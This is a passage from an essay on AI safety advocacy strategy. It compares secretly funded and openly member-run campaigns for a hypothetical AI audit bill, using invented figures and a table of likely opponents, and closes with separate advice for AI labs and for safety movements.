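Time may be the most serious problem. A group with 2,000 members that doubled every year would need nine years to reach a million. The Anti-Saloon League took about 25 years to get the Prohibition amendment, even though it could recruit through thousands of existing churches. Both are too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years.

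Movements sometimes grow much faster, especially when people already have a grievance. Most of the local restrictions on data centers came within one year. Social Change Lab researchers, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, think movements may be "particularly well-suited" to a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. A safety group in a hurry can more realistically join existing organizations than build its own, but it will then have to accept some of their goals.

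### An illustration: $20 million behind one bill

Suppose a donor has $20 million to spend on a bill requiring outside audits of the largest AI models. (These numbers are invented.) The donor could give the money to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, and the nonprofits would spend it on advertisements, research and a few congressional fellows. Or the donor could openly fund an organization whose members elect its board. This organization would spend $8 million on recruiting and local chapters, leaving $12 million for persuasion.

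The bill would cost each of four labs $100 million. If they split the cost of a $20 million campaign against it, each would pay $5 million. Reducing the bill's chance of passing by 15 percentage points would save each lab $15 million on average. The labs therefore have the same reason to fight in both cases, but other people don't.

| Possible opponents | Undisclosed intermediaries | Disclosed member organization |
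|---|---|---|
| Labs and their investors | Very likely to fight | Very likely to fight, and may start sooner because they can see the campaign |
| Small developers exempt from the bill | May suspect a hidden plan to regulate them next | Fewer, if some of them join |
| Journalists and watchdog groups | Very likely after a leak | Unlikely, since there is little to expose |
| AI ethics researchers | Likely to object to one donor setting the agenda | Some may become allies if the bill covers their concerns |
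| Legislators | Some may withdraw to avoid embarrassment | Some may resent pressure from voters in their districts |
| The campaign's own supporters | Few, since nobody has joined anything | Members may reject a compromise |

Suppose the secret campaign would give the bill a 50% chance of passing and the open one 42%, because it has less to spend on persuasion. The labs' campaign lowers these chances to 35% and 27%. If exposure would lower the secret campaign's chance by another 20 points, the two campaigns are equally likely to succeed when the chance of exposure before the vote is 40%. If exposure is less likely than that, secrecy gives this one bill a better chance.

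The secret campaign loses its advantage if the bill takes several years. With a 20% chance of exposure each year, it has about a 49% chance of being exposed within three years, which lowers its chance of success to about 25%, slightly below the open campaign's. Exposure after the vote could also help opponents repeal the law, while the member organization would still exist to defend it.

### Labs and movements need different advice

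Building a membership is a poor strategy for a lab, because creating and paying for a citizens' group is astroturfing, meaning running a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous movement. Customers who depend on a lab's products may defend it even without such a group.

A lab has more to gain from offering compensation and accepting enforceable limits, because it imposes burdens on other people and its technology can serve almost any purpose. It needs to distinguish limits on its own power from limits on its customers. Anthropic saw its ban on certain military uses as restraint, but the Pentagon saw it as a company claiming authority over the armed forces. Letting a court or regulator block a release would reduce the lab's own power and be less likely to provoke that reaction.

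Movements usually have little money for compensation and few formal powers to give up, but they can name their funders, share decisions with members, and restrict their money to narrow purposes such as testing models. They can also pay for the AI models they study and refuse donations from labs. This would leave many research groups poorer, but it would make it much harder to accuse them of seeking rules that benefit their funders.
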